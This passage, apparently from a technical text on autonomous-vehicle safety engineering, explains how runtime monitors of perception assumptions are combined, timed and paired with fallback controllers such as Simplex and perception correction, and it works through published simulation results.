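Engineers can read the tree and dispute its groups, which they can't easily do with a confidence score from inside a network. But each estimate is an average over a group. If nobody thought to include low sun as a factor, the wrapper gives a pedestrian hidden by glare the same 0.7% estimate as any other pedestrian in dry daylight.

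### Combining several monitors

A guarantee usually needs several assumptions, so the car needs to know how likely they are to hold together. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write them as a logical formula that is sufficient for safety. For the braking car it might be "the road has enough grip, and the camera or the radar sees clearly".
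2. Build a monitor for each assumption that reports the probability that it holds, and *calibrate* it. Among all the moments at which a calibrated monitor reports 0.9, the assumption holds in 90%.
3. Combine the probabilities in a way that fits the formula.

Suppose the formula requires two assumptions, *A* and *B*, and calibrated monitors report 0.95 and 0.90. *A* fails with a probability of 0.05 and *B* with 0.10, so at least one fails with a probability of at most 0.15. Whatever the dependence between them,

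$$P(A \text{ and } B) \geq 0.95 + 0.90 - 1 = 0.85$$

If they are independent, the probability is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. With or without independence, it can't exceed 0.90, because the probability of *B* alone is no higher than that. Here the engineers lose little by not assuming independence.

Dependence between failures matters much more when either assumption would be enough, as with the camera and the radar. If the radar fails 5% of the time and the camera 10%, and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. If the radar only fails when the camera does too, that probability is 5%. Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. That warning fits alternatives such as the camera and the radar. When both assumptions must hold, a shared cause makes their failures coincide, so multiplying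 the probabilities that each holds underestimates the probability that both do.

Real monitors are not perfectly calibrated. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the largest calibration errors of two monitors, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the standard deviations of their outputs. For reasonably accurate monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues bound the average error of the product by

$$\sigma_1\sigma_2 + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2$$

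With errors of 0.02 and standard deviations of 0.1, the bound is about 0.05. The proof requires some independence conditions and covers only two monitors.

The combined number is the confidence that the assumptions hold. The car may stay safe even when they don't, so the number underestimates safety, which is a harmless error. The verification rules out the opposite case, in which the assumptions hold but the modelled system is unsafe. If the verified model is right about what happens when the assumptions hold, overconfidence can come only from the monitors and how they are combined.

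### How well did the combined monitors predict danger?

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each controlled by a neural network. In the first, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and must reach the top within 110 steps. One monitor checked whether the starting position and measurement errors were in the verified range. The other checked whether the car moved as the model predicted. It often didn't, because the researchers chose at random between the verified hill and a steeper one.

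The second system was an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. Its monitors checked its position, its heading and whether it moved as expected. In about a third of the runs, a fin could jam, which limited how fast the vehicle turned.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the reported confidence and the actual frequency of safety.

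| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Weighted average of both | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate from both | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

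Every combination ranked the moments better than either monitor alone, though for the underwater vehicle the product barely improved on the first monitor. The last two methods had the advantage of learning from data that recorded both monitors and both assumptions together. The product needs no such data, so teams can develop their monitors independently.

The assumptions were well chosen, since when they were false the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. The monitoring was weaker. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence, but this hardly helped when the car's monitor confidences were multiplied together. In at least one band of reported confidence, the product still overstated safety by about 18 percentage points. They suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final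 test of safety.

### A monitor derived from the controller

The assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived, which concerns only the taxiing network's estimates, can serve as a different kind of monitor. It checks each new estimate against the earlier ones, without calculating probabilities.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and the network wrongly places it to the left. The controller turns right, so in the model the aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading further right. The monitor has recorded this step, and it next rejects any estimate that would not make the controller turn left, before the controller acts on it. A left turn can still keep the aircraft on the taxiway, so the alarm comes in time. A model-checking program confirmed that the modelled aircraft stays within its limits with this monitor.

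The monitor relies on the aircraft moving as the model predicts. If a wet surface makes a turn wider than expected, its record of the aircraft's position is wrong from then on.

### From alarm to safe state

A car that receives an alarm can slow down, hand over to a person or switch to a simpler controller. Each response takes time. For a car at speed *v* and distance *D* from a pedestrian, let $t_m$ be the time that the monitor needs to raise the alarm, $t_r$ the time from the alarm until the brakes bite, and *a* the braking. The car stops in time if

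$$v(t_m + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a} \leq D$$

At 15 m/s, with *D* = 40 m, $t_r$ = 0.5 s and *a* = 6 m/s², the monitor has at most 0.92 s to detect that an assumption has failed. That is long enough for a monitor that needs five images, but not for one that needs 15.

If the car hands over to a person who needs 2 s to look up, understand the scene and brake, it needs 48.75 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian even if the monitor raises the alarm immediately. If the monitor takes 0.5 s to raise the alarm, the car stops in time only below about 11.5 m/s (42 km/h). In Tempe, the operator looked up about a second before the impact.

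Monitors of lasting conditions, such as rain, a dirty lens or a hot processor, are useful even when they are slow, because their alarms don't concern a particular pedestrian and so leave more time to respond.

The third response is *Simplex*, a design that Lui Sha introduced for control systems. A complex controller runs the system as long as a simple, verified controller could still keep it safe. The simple controller has to take over before the system reaches a state from which that controller can't recover. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that switches to verified brakes 20 m from the pedestrian can't stop in time.

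### When may a verified layer use learned outputs?

A simple controller can be so cautious that the car hardly moves. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a design in which a verified safety layer detects obstacles by lidar, without any learned component. The layer is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. With *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 m, for example, it detects any obstacle at least 0.5 m high from 30 m away. Given the car's reaction delay and braking ability, that distance allows a top speed of about 16 m/s. The layer is certain to detect a 0.4 m obstacle only within 20 m, so the car would have to stay below about 13 m/s to avoid hitting one.

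If the learned software misses an obstacle, this layer stops the car. But it doesn't know where the lanes are, so it also stops for obstacles beside the road. Lane positions come from a learned component, and safety standards normally keep such outputs out of a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues ask when the layer can use them without losing its guarantee, which is that a failure of the learned obstacle detector alone never causes a collision. The answer depends on how information flows between the learned component and that detector:

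- If neither passes information to the other, the safety layer may use the component's output. Lane detection is their example.
- If the component feeds the obstacle detector, the layer may not use it. An error in a shared preprocessing step could blind both the detector and the layer that is supposed to catch its mistakes.
- If the component uses the detector's output, as a route planner does, Bansal and colleagues exclude it, because the information would run in a circle that their analysis doesn't cover.

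The guarantee therefore holds only while lane detection works. Suppose both learned components fail, and the lane error alone has a 20% chance of causing an accident, while the missed obstacle has a 50% chance if nothing intervenes. Suppose also that the lane error has a 40% chance of misleading the new safety layer. Under the paper's formulas, the chance of an accident is then 20% with the old safety layer, 36% with the new one and 60% with none. The new layer is worse here because it may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and ignore it, while the old layer would have braked.

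Bansal and colleagues accept this because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and because earlier designs assumed working brakes. But working lane detection is harder to ensure than working brakes, which engineers can test on a bench, because snow or worn paint can hide lane markings. Ferreira and colleagues also mention an attack in which someone paints black lines on a road so that a network mistakes them for a lane. The rule about information flow also doesn't prevent lane and obstacle detection from failing together. In the tested software, both use the same camera and lidar data, so glare could affect both without either passing anything to the other.

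In the simulations, the researchers made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it every time with the learned software alone and always stopped with either safety layer. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never hit it, but it finished its route in only one of ten runs with the old layer, compared with seven with the layer that used lane information.

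The layer can also send information the other way, by giving the planning software the missed obstacle's location and requesting a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan fails its check. In a separate simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 runs this way. The researchers never tested both directions in one system. They also assumed that no sensor fails and that obstacles don't move towards the car, so the guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

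### Acting on the riskiest possibility

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a method that keeps the original controller running and corrects its input, instead of switching to another controller. A perception contract lists the estimates that each true state may produce, so software can use it in reverse to find all the true states that could have produced a given estimate. The software then passes the riskiest of these states to the controller. If the detector reports 35 m and the true distance could be anything from 28 to 37 m, the controller receives 28 m and brakes the car.

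This is safe if the list of possible states includes the true one and any action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. Braking meets the second condition, since a car that stops within 28 m also stops within 37 m. Steering is harder, because if the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other.

Miao and colleagues simulated a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle, on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with learned perception. In the other 45, the car collided or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and journeys in these cases took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

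The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to the first condition. They had learned the lists of possible states from about 5,000 examples, and on test data the list included the true state in only 91.2% of cases. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the successful runs must have had some of these gaps too. The steering controller also mattered, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same perception and correction.

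### Monitors have assumptions too

One objection to monitors is that they also depend on assumptions that can fail. The lidar layer depends on a working lidar, a wrapper depends on test images that represent the road, and a calibrated monitor may lose its calibration in new conditions. A second monitor that checks the first needs assumptions as well. Ruchkin and colleagues leave the monitoring of other monitors' assumptions to future work.

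One reply is that a monitor's assumptions can be easier to check than those of the system it monitors. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors. Engineers can test a thermometer or analyse a geometric rule for lidar far more thoroughly than they can test a pedestrian detector. This reply is weaker when the monitor is itself a neural network.

A monitor can help without being perfect, as long as it fails at different times from the part it watches. Failures with a shared cause limit this benefit, as they do for redundant sensors. If half of a detector's dangerous failures come from glare that also blinds the monitor, the monitor can at best halve the risk.

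Designers can also choose what happens when a monitor stops working. If the car brakes only when it receives an alarm, it can't tell a broken monitor from a safe road, because it receives no alarm in either case. If the car drives only while it keeps receiving an "all clear", it stops when the monitor stops working. A faulty monitor could still keep sending a wrong "all clear", so someone has to test for that, for instance by regularly feeding it an image with a known fault.

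All these precautions add false alarms. At ten images a second, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless images raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. If one image in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 95% of those, fewer than one alarm in ten is genuine. Waiting for three alarms in a row removes many false ones but takes another 0.2 s, in which the braking car travels 3 m. People who receive mostly false alarms may also learn to ignore them.

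The right threshold for stopping depends on how much worse a missed danger is than an unnecessary stop. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the car should stop whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.01%. None of the monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues tested could support such a rule, because their average calibration errors were between 8 and 33 percentage points. A milder response, such as slowing down, does less harm when the alarm is false, so the car can use it on weaker evidence than it would need for a full stop.
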